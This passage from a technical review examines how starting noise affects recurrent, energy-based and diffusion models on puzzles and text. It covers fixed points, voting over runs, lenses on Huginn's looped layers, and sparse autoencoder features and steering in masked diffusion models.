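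Ren and Liu tried to explain why the model gets stuck in a wrong state by counting rule violations on the decoded board, adding one for every extra copy of a digit in a row, column or box. Along the line from the spurious fixed point to the correct one, the count rises slightly before it falls to zero, a pattern that resembles the ridge at z = 0. They say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises this count.

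They call rival fixed points "ubiquitous" among the Sudokus that HRM solves after a delay, but they give no percentage. HRM fails on 45% of the hard Sudokus in the test set, but that includes runs that never settle, so 45% is only an upper limit on how often it ends at a spurious fixed point. Such points were rarer on mazes. The map shows only a flat slice of a state space with hundreds of dimensions, so the rule that HRM ends at the nearer fixed point might not hold for starting points outside that slice.

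A correct answer isn't always a fixed point either. On very easy puzzles, such as a completed Sudoku with one row blanked out, HRM kept its solution stable only about 75% of the time. In some runs it reached the right answer and then overwrote it.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller relative of HRM, normally runs without noise. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) added Gaussian noise to its state at every round of updates, without retraining it, and ran it 100 times on a puzzle it normally fails. It stayed in the same wrong region in 92 runs, and left that region and solved the puzzle in the other 8.

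The 8% figure comes from one puzzle, so it is not a general rate, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%. A small study can easily miss an outcome this rare. If 8% of runs succeed, five runs will all fail 66% of the time. In the experiment, none of the 5 runs in the smallest batch escaped, and only 1 of the 25 runs in the next batch did.

Sghaier and colleagues also varied when they added the noise. Schedules that added no noise at the first step were about 6 percentage points less accurate than those that added it early. A small amount of noise near the ridge can change which valley a run enters, but the same amount at the bottom of a valley usually has no lasting effect. The first few updates are therefore the natural place to look for what decides the outcome.

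### Voting as evidence that the draw matters

Several solvers run the same puzzle from many random starts and keep one result, a method their developers call voting. Voting can improve accuracy only if different starts sometimes lead to different answers. A puzzle can contribute to the improvement only if some runs get it right and others get it wrong, so a gain of 10 percentage points means that this happens on at least 10% of puzzles.

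AKOrN, the solver built from simulated oscillators, has the largest gain. In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024), each Sudoku cell has oscillators that start from the given digit, or from a random direction if the cell is blank. On test boards with fewer given digits than the training boards, running the model for longer raised the share of completely correct boards from 17% to 52%.

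Miyato and colleagues then used *energy-based voting*. AKOrN has a formula that assigns an energy E to any state of its oscillators. From K random starts, the rule keeps the run k with the lowest energy after the last step T:

k* = argminₖ E(z_T⁽ᵏ⁾)

Kubo and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points, to 89.5%, with 4,096 starts. So on roughly two boards in five, whether AKOrN found the solution depended on the random start. Taking a majority vote over the starts instead did not help.

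AKOrN's low-energy states tended to give correct boards, so the energy works as a score. This held even though training rewarded only correct boards and the model's updates don't always lower the energy.

Kubo and colleagues proposed *confidence-based voting*, which needs no energy. For each blank cell, it takes the probability of the model's most likely digit. It averages these probabilities over all the blank cells and keeps the run with the highest average:

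confidence(k) = (1/|L|) Σ_{l ∈ L} maxⱼ P(cell l holds digit j in run k)

where L is the set of blank cells. With three blank cells, a run with top probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 has a confidence of 0.98. It beats a run with 0.99, 0.60 and 0.55, whose confidence is 0.71.

On the same test, also with 4,096 starts, this rule reached 94.4%, compared with the 89.5% that Miyato and colleagues had reported for energy-based voting. Kubo and colleagues say the reason is unclear, but suggest that confidence may indicate more directly than energy whether a board is correct. Unless differences between the trained models explain part of the gap, the lowest-energy rule passed over a correct run on at least 4.9% of boards.

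The most common answer may be wrong. Sghaier and colleagues compared it with the answer that received TRM's highest correctness score. That score comes from a small output layer trained to predict whether the current answer is right.

| Task | Runs | Single run | Most frequent answer | Highest score | At least one run right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of pencil puzzle | 100 | 80.0% | 86.2% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
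| N-Queens, 16 × 16 board | 20 | 48.1% | 43.1% | 75.5% | not given |
| Mazes, any shortest path accepted | 100 | 90.8% | 93.2% | 91.3% | 98.0% |

In N-Queens, the solver has to complete a chessboard so that no queen attacks another, and a puzzle may have many solutions. Correct runs are spread over those solutions, while wrong runs often give identical boards, so the most common board can be wrong even when most runs are correct. In that case, an interpreter who studied only the most typical run would be explaining a wrong answer.

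The maze results show why a small gain from voting is weak evidence that the noise draw doesn't matter. At least one run was right on 98% of mazes, but choosing a run by its score raised accuracy by only half a percentage point over a run without noise, because the selection rule missed many of the correct runs.

Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Kubo and colleagues compared 32 starts per puzzle for ItrSA++, their small recurrent solver. When it got a Sudoku wrong, its confidence varied widely between starts, but when it got a maze wrong, its confidence was high and nearly the same from every start.

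Training a model from random starts makes its answers depend less on the random draw, but some dependence remains. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang and colleagues trained a network like TRM with random starts and some noise at each step. With 64 iterations, it solved 93.0% of hard Sudokus from one start and 99.8% when they ran 128 starts and kept the run whose state moved least over its last few iterations. So for at least 6.8% of the puzzles, some starts led to the right answer and others didn't. For a TRM trained from a fixed start, this selection rule could do worse than a majority vote, because that model also settles firmly on wrong answers.

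They sort puzzles into four kinds that an interpreter needs to treat differently. Some have no fixed point with a correct answer, so every run fails. Some have both correct and incorrect fixed points. In others, the correct fixed point has a narrow basin, so few starts reach it. The last kind has one correct fixed point with a broad basin, and for those puzzles a single run may represent the rest quite well.

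### Models that learn the energy

AKOrN's energy comes from a fixed formula. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, introduced the Energy-Based Reasoner, in which a small transformer learns the energy of each internal state. To solve a puzzle, the model:

1. draws a starting state from a normal distribution;
2. rescales the state and adds fresh noise;
3. computes the energy and moves the state a step downhill;
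4. puts the state back on a sphere of fixed size, so that it can't grow without limit;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the slope is nearly flat or the step limit is reached, then decodes the answer.

If the model runs several times, it keeps the answer with the lowest energy. Its training loss includes a term intended to remove energy minima at wrong answers. This term encourages runs to settle on right answers and discourages them from settling on wrong ones.

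One run solved 99.4% of hard Sudokus, and the best of five solved 99.9%. The random draw decides the outcome on at least half a percent of the puzzles, far less than AKOrN's 40%. The two models had different training and test sets, so we can't tell from this comparison whether learning the energy made the difference. Chen and colleagues also note that runs can still settle at spurious low points in the energy. Choosing the run with the flattest slope gave them the right answer less often than choosing the one with the lowest energy.

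On puzzles with many solutions, the model was meant to give different answers from different noise. For 8 × 8 N-Queens boards with five to seven queens missing, a single run always gave a valid board, and 20 runs together found 98.1% of the available solutions. On 10 × 10 boards, 20 runs found 92.0%. The noise strongly affected which correct answer the model gave, with almost no effect on whether the answer was correct.

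Part of this came from the training method. At each stage of training, the model runs several trajectories and learns only from the one closest to a valid solution. It can also match the trajectory to whichever valid solution fits it best. Without either kind of matching, accuracy on the 8 × 8 boards was 65.4%, because training pushed trajectories heading for one valid solution towards another.

The evidence for language comes from the Energy-Based Transformers of Gladstone and colleagues, which refine a random guess for each token. Choosing the best of five candidates improved perplexity by 4–8% early in training and by 10–14% later. On a test of matching brackets, a model trained with the full recipe improved its perplexity by 7.2% with more steps alone, and by 18.7% when it also chose among candidates. A version trained without noise in its descent steps improved by about 17% whether or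 not it chose among candidates.

Those gains show that the candidates differ, but not that they lie in different valleys. One candidate may have a lower energy simply because it has travelled further down the same valley. Training also pushes the energy towards a single valley around the correct token. Running the candidates for much longer would show which explanation is right, since they should converge if they share a valley and stay apart if they don't.

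The same runs suggest testing harder tokens first, such as "fox" and "problem". For these, the energy stayed higher and didn't settle within the steps allowed, so more of the starting noise may remain in the predictions. For easy tokens such as "the" and "but", the energy was low and settled quickly.

### Diffusion models, where the noise selects the output

A diffusion model learns to turn samples of noise into samples that resemble its training data. A request for a photograph of a dog has many good answers, so different draws of noise should give different dogs. If every draw gave the same dog, the model would have failed to learn the variety in its data. The two-valley example corresponds to training data with half the points at 1 and half at −1. Both valleys are correct answers, and about half the runs should end in each.

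When an image model's sampler adds no randomness after the start, the starting noise and the prompt together determine the whole picture, and some starting noise suits a prompt better than others. Huang and colleagues cite work on "golden noise", in which a second network adjusts the starting noise to suit the prompt, so that the image matches the prompt more closely. They tried something similar on Sudoku, training a small network to propose the starting state. Accuracy was 84.0% with this network, 86.0% with random starts and 84.1% with a fixed start. Testing one such network is limited evidence, but the result fits the difference between the tasks, because a Sudoku with one solution has no alternative correct answers for the noise to select between.

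Image researchers have also found that separately trained diffusion models often turn the same noise into similar pictures. Where that holds, the picture a given noise sample produces depends largely on the training data and the sampling method, and less on chance differences between training runs. A researcher could then compare two models on the same noise sample and expect roughly the same picture.

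This may not hold for text. The comparison requires two language models trained separately with the same recipe. Both must start from the same canvas and, for a sampler like DiffusionGemma's, use the same random numbers at every later step. Even then, small differences between the models could make them accept different tokens early on and then revise different drafts.

How much the answers should vary depends on the prompt. Fifty draws of the noise on "Write a story about a dog" should give fifty different stories, whereas any answer other than "Paris" to "The capital of France is" would be an error. For the stories, an interpreter can separate features that are active in every run, such as one for dogs, from features that are active in only some, such as one for terriers that is active in six.

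### Studying each outcome separately

When runs on one prompt end differently, the following procedure keeps the outcomes apart.

1. **Collect the runs.** Keep the prompt, weights and settings fixed, and save each starting state, the later random numbers, the intermediate states and the answer. An outcome that occurs in 1% of runs takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.
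2. **Group them by outcome.** For a Sudoku, the completed board defines the group. For text, the researcher has to decide in advance which differences count, for example refusing a request versus complying with it. It is also worth clustering the final states, because runs with the same answer may have reached it from different fixed points.
3. **Estimate each group's frequency**, with a confidence interval, under the model's normal noise and stopping rule. Artificial starts are useful for mapping basins but say nothing about how often users meet each outcome.
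4. **Interpret each group separately.** Averages, features and patching results can be computed within a group and then compared across groups. If a feature is active in every "Paris" run and no "Lyon" run, its overall average of 0.5 describes none of them.
5. **Look for what decides between them.** A feature that separates the groups at the last step may only reflect the answer already chosen. A feature that predicts the group before the answers differ is a better candidate for the cause, and changing it should change the outcome.

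For models that start from continuous numbers, researchers can carry out the last step by bisection. They take one starting vector that leads to "Paris" and one that leads to "Lyon", and connect them by a path along which the vector's length stays constant. They then test the midpoint, keep the half in which the answer changes, and repeat. Ten rounds narrow the location of the change to about a thousandth of the path.

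The result is a pair of nearly identical starts with different answers. Comparing their states after each pass shows when the tiny gap between them begins to grow, and in which tokens and layers. Both runs have to use the same random numbers after the start, or those numbers could cause the difference in answers. The method finds only one point where the answer changes, even if the path has several, so it should be repeated with other pairs. It doesn't work for DiffusionGemma's starting canvas, because there is no midpoint between two random tokens. A researcher can instead copy tokens from one canvas into the same positions in the other, a few at a time, until the answer changes.

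### Circuits and features in energy-based models

Very little of this work exists for energy-based models. The papers on AKOrN, Energy-Based Transformers and Energy-Based Reasoners measure accuracy, energy and convergence, but none traces a circuit for a reasoning task or trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. Ren and Liu's study of HRM is closer to interpretability, but it maps the paths of whole states without identifying the components that change those states.

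Some of the usual tools should carry over easily. An Energy-Based Transformer for text refines a prediction over tokens, so a researcher can read that prediction at every step without a logit lens. An Energy-Based Reasoner can decode an answer from any intermediate state.

Circuits are harder to study because the network's forward pass computes the energy, but the state moves according to the energy's slope, which the model computes by backpropagating through the same network. A component can therefore contribute little to the energy and still have a large effect on the direction of the next step. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000z) to an energy changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. Patching experiments on these models would need to measure the effect on the update as well as on the energy. The Energy-Based Reasoner for Sudoku would be a practical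 model to start with because it has only 1.8 million parameters and its code is public.

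## Choosing which step and layer to read in a recurrent model

When Huginn makes 32 passes through its four repeated layers, it produces 128 internal states for each token, and a researcher has to choose which to interpret. A state from the first few passes may still carry much of the starting noise, so a pattern found there may appear only in that run. A state from the last few passes is less likely to carry the noise, but it may contain little beyond the answer the model is about to give. Someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer needs a state that has lost the noise but still contains more than the answer, and such a state may not exist.

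### Two lenses that disagree

The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of pass. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, label Huginn's four repeated layers R1 to R4 and decode the state s after each one in two ways:

logit lens: scores = norm(s) W
coda lens: scores = norm(C(norm(s))) W

Here W is the output matrix that gives every token a score, and norm rescales the state. The *coda lens* first runs the state through C, the two final layers that Huginn applies after its last pass.

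They ran Huginn for 16 passes on questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and told it to return only the final answer, so any intermediate steps had to happen inside the loop. They ran each of 100 questions once and recorded the rank of the model's eventual prediction after every layer. Huginn gets only 19% of these questions right, so the test tracks the model's answer whether or not it was correct.

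The two lenses gave opposite results at R4. These are the five highest-scoring tokens for one question on the last pass:

| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The same pattern held across the 100 questions. The eventual prediction ranked high under the logit lens at most layers but fell sharply at R4 on each pass, while under the coda lens it ranked high at R4 and low elsewhere. R4 is the natural layer to read because it ends each pass, but someone who applied only the logit lens there would conclude that the state had nothing to do with arithmetic.

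Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 is unusual because its output goes to R1 on the next pass or, after the last pass, to the coda. The coda never receives R1's output in normal operation, so the poor readings it gives for R1 may reflect an unfamiliar input more than missing information.

### The search for intermediate results

To test whether Huginn solves problems in steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 questions that it answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 for 2 × 3 + 1. If the model first computed 6 and then used it, the rank of "6" should improve before the rank of "7". They read R3 with the logit lens and R4 with the coda lens, where the decoded tokens made the most sense.

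Both digits rose quickly in the first few passes, with the final result generally ahead of the intermediate one. For most questions their order reversed around pass 6. This could mean that the model revised its answer using the intermediate result, but the researchers left that question for later work. They conclude that there is little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, though their tools may have missed subtler reasoning.

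The comparison is weaker than it looks because its reference token was "the". Nearly all the top tokens at these layers are digits, and any digit would rank above "the" on an arithmetic question. A digit irrelevant to the problem would have been a better control.

The accuracy results agree with the lens results. On the GSM8K math problems, Huginn without written reasoning scored 3.1% with 4 passes and 4.9% with 32. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. Without written reasoning, it answered between 61 and 65 of the 1,319 problems correctly when run for 16 to 256 passes, and a different draw of the starting noise could easily cause that much variation.

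Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a lens that accounts for the intervening layers. They measured how small changes in a state affect a later target state, averaged this over 1,000 texts, and used the average to carry a state forward before decoding it. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was already the top token on passes 2 and 3. It appeared again on passes 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15 with lenses aimed at later targets.

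Each of these lenses worked only for the one or two passes before its target. In earlier passes, its output doesn't reflect what the state contains, so a researcher who used a single lens for the whole loop could wrongly conclude that the model found the answer at the pass where the lens started working. When Wang and Reid used only a few targets, information seemed to build up with depth, but this trend disappeared when they used a target at the end of every pass.

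Their result shows that the answer appears early, which fits the fast rise that Lu and colleagues saw, but it doesn't show an intermediate step, which here would be "Japan". When asked for the currency of the boot-shaped country, Huginn answered wrongly, and "Italy" was almost undetectable at every depth.

The two papers report different results for the plain logit lens. Wang and Reid found that its top token matched the model's output at 15–25% of positions throughout the loop, with no drop at R4. They averaged over all positions in eight prompts, whereas Lu and colleagues read only the last position of arithmetic questions. The failure at R4 may depend on the task or the position, so researchers would need to check for it on their own prompts.

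### What repeated draws could change

With one run per question, differences between questions and differences between noise draws are mixed together. If Q is the number of questions, K the number of draws for each, σ_q² the variance between questions and σ_n² the variance between draws, the uncertainty in an average rank is:

Var(average) = σ_q²/Q + σ_n²/(QK)

For the 100 arithmetic questions, K was 1. More draws would shrink only the second term, but they are needed to estimate σ_n².

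The opposite readings at R4 would probably recur with a new draw of the starting noise, because they appeared on every pass and the coda's position in the network plausibly explains them. Results for individual questions are less certain. A new draw could change which digit leads on an early pass, whether the reversal near pass 6 occurs, and even which questions are among the 67, since a question qualified only if Huginn answered it correctly on that run.

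After the first pass, three example questions gave almost identical lists of top tokens, with "heavier", "colleges" and "akis" at R4 each time. This suggests that noise has little effect on the top tokens even at this early stage, but only if the code used a different random start for each question.

### Each layer has its own fixed point

Readings can differ between layers even after the model has settled. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, show why with a short proof. Suppose a full pass leaves the state X unchanged:

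R4(R3(R2(R1(X)))) = X

Applying R1 to both sides, and writing Y for R1(X), gives:

R1(R4(R3(R2(Y)))) = Y

So Y, the state after R1, is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later. The same argument works for R2 and R3. The four states can all differ, in which case the model keeps moving around the same closed path. Once the model has settled, a researcher can read any pass, but the choice of layer still matters.

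They also prove that attention settles with the states. An attention head is a part of a layer that decides which earlier tokens to take information from. For a given layer, the change in its attention pattern A from one pass to the next is limited by the change in its input X:

|A(Xₜ) − A(Xₜ₋₁)| ≤ c |Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁|

The constant c depends on the layer's weights and the size of its inputs. The proof doesn't require the two inputs to come from the same run, so the inequality also applies to runs from two different noise draws. If the states of all tokens nearly agree between the two runs, the attention patterns must nearly agree too. How closely the states must agree depends on c.

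Blayney and colleagues ran trained recurrent models on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its value on pass 128. The states converged quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use a loop, but kept drifting in Ouro. Ouro's attention patterns were similar from pass to pass over the first eight passes, but its layers began to behave differently when it ran well beyond the four passes used in training.

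Huginn's layers don't resemble those of an ordinary model, even when its computation converges. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention and compared the profile with that of a matching non-looped model. The correlation was 0.89 for the converted Llama and 0.81 for a version of Parcae, but −0.24 for Huginn. What early, middle and late layers usually do is therefore a poor guide to what Huginn's layers do.

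The orbits and drifts that Geiping and colleagues plotted turned out to be rare. They affected about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens on GSM8K without a system prompt. With Geiping and colleagues' long persona prompt, they affected 0.14% of tokens, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. These figures depend on a loose definition of a fixed point, which required at least 90% of the states examined for a token to have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final one. Two vectors of equal length at that threshold still differ by 32% of their length, so smaller orbits would count as fixed points.

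### When the model settles on a token

A state can keep changing long after the model's answer is fixed. Olszowiec and colleagues measured when each happened in their eight looped models. They called a token settled if the state's steps in the last third of the loop were less than a quarter as long as those in the first third. To track the answer, they applied the model's own output layers to the state at each pass, and called the token decided from the first pass after which the most likely output token never changed.

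| Model | Tokens settled | Answer tokens decided on pass 1 | Pass by which 90% were decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 98–99% | 28–42% | 8–11 of 16 |
| Rec-OLMo | 100% | 83–93% | 1–2 of 16 |
| Parcae | 100% | 85–90% | 2–3 of 8 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 93–96% | 83–92% | 1–2 of 6 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 10–19% | 70–85% | 2–5 of 6 |
| LoopUS | 100% | 29–36% | 2 of 20 |

Huginn's predictions settle gradually. On average, 33% of tokens are settled on the first pass, and the top prediction changes about 1.4 to 1.7 times per token, depending on the set of prompts. This makes Huginn the most promising of these models for studying how an answer forms. In Rec-OLMo, most tokens are settled after one pass, so a researcher would have to look inside that pass, where the starting noise has had the least time to fade.

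Olszowiec and colleagues ran Huginn for only 16 passes, so some tokens they counted as decided might have changed on later passes. They also used one fixed seed. Averages over many tokens would probably look similar with another seed, but the pass on which a particular token is decided might change.

The last pass isn't always the best one to read. In tests on the prompt, where the true next token is known, Huginn's accuracy rose from 45% to 62% across passes, with 95% of the gain in place by passes 8 to 10. The base versions of Ouro were most accurate around pass 3 or 4, close to the four passes they were trained with, while the reasoning-tuned versions were often most accurate on the first or second. In all the models, 3–11% of prompt tokens had a correct prediction at some pass but a wrong one at the last. A majority vote over passes never beat the best single pass.

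They also tested whether attention heads change function during the loop. For each head in the last looped layer, they computed eight statistics, such as how much attention goes to the previous token and how widely attention spreads. Each head's statistics changed much less between passes than they differed from those of other heads. In Huginn, the ratio of the change between passes to the difference between heads was between 0.15 and 0.23, where 0 means a head's statistics did not change.

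Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that studying the attention heads on one pass is enough to know their roles on all of them. Their evidence is too narrow to establish this, since it covers one layer and shows where heads attend but not what information they pass on. In a separate test, where the prompt stated the answer before asking the question, attention from Huginn's last prompt token to the answer rose across passes from 0.43 to 2.04 times the level under uniform attention. A head can have the same general attention pattern on every pass and still attend to the relevant words only on later ones.

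After a recurrent model has settled on a token, its state may keep changing without affecting the choice. Luo and Yu (2026) found in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* that the leading answer in Huginn and Ouro can already match the final one while the scores are still changing. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) describes a more extreme case in a 30-million-parameter recurrent model trained on synthetic facts. The correct answer took the lead within a single pass, typically the first for questions that needed one fact and the fourth for those that needed ten. After that, about 96% of the state's squared movement was a change in length, which the output layer ignores. The intermediate facts were never readable through the vocabulary.

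The straight-line distance between states would suggest that this model was still computing after its choice was settled, so it is worth measuring a state's direction and length separately.

### Tokens settle at different times

No single pass suits every token. In *Rethinking at Fixed Points*, the second part of *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang and colleagues measured the relative change in each token's state from one pass to the next:

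ρᵣ = |hᵣ − hᵣ₋₁| / |hᵣ₋₁|

A token counted as converged once ρ stayed below 2% for the rest of a 32-pass run. All but two of the 13,709 positions converged, though at different depths. Later tokens could converge before earlier ones, and a token's position in the text only weakly predicted the depth at which it converged, with a rank correlation of 0.14.

The model that Huang and colleagues call Huginn is their own 100-million-parameter network, trained with the original Huginn's method for choosing the number of passes, but with an average of only 5. Its median token converged at pass 7. In a similar network trained with an average of 25 passes, the median was pass 11. Neither number should be used for the original Huginn, the released 3.5-billion-parameter model.

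A slowly converging token can also pass the test with a 2% step while it is still far from its endpoint. If each step is a fraction q of the one before, the steps that follow a step of size ρ add up to ρq/(1 − q). After a 2% step, the state still has 8% to go if q = 0.8, and 38% if q = 0.95.

### Stability across passes and across draws

Most of these measurements follow a single run through the loop. Blayney and colleagues compared each state with the state at pass 128 of the same run, and Huang and colleagues compared states from neighbouring passes. Blayney and colleagues average some results over five random seeds, but those seeds set the initial weights of untrained networks, not the starting noise.

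Their results can still help with the question of noise, if runs from different draws share an endpoint s*. The distance between two runs on pass i can't exceed the sum of their distances from that endpoint:

|sᵢ − s′ᵢ| ≤ |sᵢ − s*| + |s′ᵢ − s*|

If two runs from different draws share the endpoint s* and are both within 3% of it by pass 12, they are within 6% of each other, so the convergence curve gives an upper limit on the disagreement between draws. If the runs have different endpoints, the curve gives no such limit, however smooth it looks. Whether the endpoints match has not been measured, but running the same prompts from a second draw and comparing the states on pass 128 would test this.

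Wang and Reid give an indirect reason to expect Huginn runs that start from different noise to agree. When they replaced the prompt's embedding partway through the loop, as late as pass 12 of 16, the model switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, and the old answer faded within about two passes. A state that loses an old answer this quickly may well lose its starting noise too. But Wang and Reid tracked readable answers, and noise could last longer in directions that don't affect the output.

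### Mapping agreement before interpreting anything

The following procedure shows which states are stable enough to interpret. It extends the test for fading noise to every layer and pass.

1. **Collect the states.** Take a few hundred prompts of the kind under study and run each from 20 independent noise draws, feeding every run the same text. Save the state after each of R1 to R4 on every pass. For Huginn at 32 passes, this takes about 27 megabytes per token position at two bytes per number.
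2. **Measure agreement in each cell.** For each combination of layer and pass, compute D_same, the average squared distance between two draws of the same prompt, and D_diff, the average squared distance between draws of different prompts. The agreement is 1 − D_same/D_diff. It is near 0 when the state is all noise and 1 when the noise has gone. If D_same is 2 and D_diff is 10, the agreement is 0.8, meaning that about 80% of the variance comes from the prompt.
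3. **Plot the map.** Put the four layers in rows and the passes in columns. Plot the least stable tokens separately.
4. **Add a map for the readout.** Decode each cell with a lens that works there, and record how often two draws give the same top token.
5. **Mark when the answer is decided.** Do this for each draw, since the pass may vary.
6. **Choose the cells, then test them on new prompts.** With 128 cells to choose from, a few will look stable by chance.

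Suppose agreement at R3 is 0.3 on pass 2 and 0.9 from pass 6 onward, and the model reaches its answer on pass 9 in nearly all draws. Passes 6 to 8 at R3 are then the place to study how the model reaches that answer. Any later pass works for studying the finished answer, as long as the layer stays the same.

Sometimes a model's choice of token is settled before the noise has faded. This may happen for the third of Huginn's tokens that are settled on the first pass. Only the early states could then show how the choice was made, and a researcher has to study them over many draws of the noise. If noise and prompt contribute equally to a state, averaging 20 draws raises the prompt's share of the variance from 50% to 95%. This works only when the draws form a single cluster. If they form several, each cluster needs its own map.

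## Finding features that hold across noise and denoising steps

Suppose a researcher finds a France feature at one layer and denoising step. The feature may still be inactive when the same prompt runs from new noise. It may be active at another step but represent something different there. It may have no effect on the output, or be missing from a second sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations. A feature can pass a test for any one of these problems and fail the rest. Studies of diffusion models have mostly tested what features represent and whether they affect the output.

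### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation a into coefficients z, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an approximation â:

z = ReLU(W_E a + b_E)
â = W_D z + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to make this loss small:

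loss = |a − â|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared term penalises reconstruction errors. The other term penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. If one dictionary reconstructs an activation with coefficients 3 and 1, and another does it equally well with 2, 2 and 2, the first has the lower loss because its coefficients sum to 4 rather than 6. Many recent versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

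The dictionary's training loss does not distinguish noise from information about the prompt. Gaussian noise has no preferred directions, so a few dozen features can reconstruct very little of it. If a dictionary trained on Huginn's first pass explained little of the variance, the starting noise would be the most likely cause.

### Choosing the training activations

An ordinary language model produces one activation per layer for each token of a text. In a diffusion model, that activation also changes with the noise level, so the researcher has to decide which activations to collect.

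In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) masked a random share of the tokens in real text, between 0 and 1, and recorded a single pass through the model. They trained one dictionary on activations from masked positions and another on activations from unmasked ones. It is reasonable to expect different features from the two, because the model has to predict the word at a masked position but receives it as input at an unmasked one.

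This method covers every masking rate, but it only approximates text generation. During generation, the visible words are the model's own, and many samplers fill in the easiest positions first, so the remaining gaps aren't random. Before relying on such a dictionary, a researcher can record activations from real generation runs and check that the dictionary reconstructs them as well as it reconstructs its training data.

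Training on all masking rates doesn't guarantee that each feature works at all of them. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tested this on MDLM, a masked diffusion model with 124 million parameters. They computed each feature's effect size at five noise levels. The effect size is the difference in the feature's average activation between two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, divided by its standard deviation. For the 20 most discriminating features in each layer, the effect size typically varied by 14–22% of its mean. One sentiment feature's effect size rose from 0.007 on nearly clean text to 0.170 on nearly all-masked text, so the feature would look useless if tested only on finished sentences.

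A steady effect size doesn't establish what a feature means, either. Feature 6047 in the same model had an effect size of 0.08 to 0.10 for positive reviews at every noise level. But the words it promotes most include "midfield", "winger" and "Championship", and its effect size for sports against business news is 0.60. It is much more likely a sports feature that is slightly more active on positive reviews.

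Separating the effects of the text from chance effects of the noise again requires running each prompt with several noise samples. All runs of a prompt should go in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of the training data.

### What the dictionaries for text diffusion contain

Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features on two masked diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, using six layers of each. For comparison, they did the same with two ordinary language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

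Wang and colleagues tested whether the reconstructions preserve what the model needs by replacing a with â and measuring the change in the model's loss. This replacement usually makes predictions worse in ordinary models, but in the early layers of Dream and LLaDA it made them slightly better when few features were active. They treat this as a strength of the dictionaries. For interpretation the result is mixed, because a faithful copy should leave the loss unchanged. An improvement means that the reconstruction has altered the computation, perhaps by removing something that was interfering with it.

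They also had GPT-4o-mini describe features from their strongest examples, then use each description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. It got 13 of 14 predictions right for a feature described as the Internet of Things, but only 4 of 14 for one described as the lowercase letter "e".

Features also change as the model fills in the text. Wang and colleagues ran Dream on 800 GSM8K maths problems, unmasking one token at each of 128 steps, and compared the most active features at each position from one step to the next. When the sampler chose positions in random order, the features changed little and the model got 8% of the answers right. When the sampler started with the positions where the model was most confident, accuracy was 56% or 59%, depending on how the sampler measured confidence. In those runs, features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled,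 while features in deep layers kept changing even after the token was fixed.

The paper suggests that these patterns could help in designing better samplers, though three orderings are too few to establish a link between the patterns and accuracy. Dream's attention runs in both directions, so the features at a word can change after it is unmasked, as later words are filled in. Anyone who reports a feature at the word "Paris" therefore also has to report the denoising step.

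### Steering diffusion models and ordinary models

*Steering* tests whether a feature has a causal effect by adding its direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Wang and colleagues scored each attempt by the gain in the intended concept plus 0.3 times the relative improvement in perplexity, a measure of how natural the text is. The table gives average scores at four of the six layers.

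| Layer | Qwen-2.5-7B | Dream, masked-position features | Dream, unmasked-position features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream's best score beat Qwen's at five of the six layers, with the largest gap at the deepest layer. The gap may reflect heavier steering rather than better features, because Dream's steering adds the direction at every position on each of 30 denoising steps, while an ordinary model is steered in a single left-to-right pass. Comparing the two with the same total amount of steering, or the same change in output probabilities, would help separate feature quality from the amount of steering.

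### When words and topics form

Steering at every step may be wasteful if the model has already settled what the researcher wants to change. Zhou and colleagues looked at when that happens in four models: MDLM and SEDD, with 124 million parameters each, and the much larger Dream and LLaDA. They applied a logit lens at each layer and denoising step, and counted how often its top token matched the token in the finished text. MDLM's percentages were:

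| Denoising step | Block 0 (first layer) | Block 5 | Block 11 (last layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Middle | 11.3 | 37.9 | 60.1 |
| Last | 20.9 | 54.9 | 86.9 |

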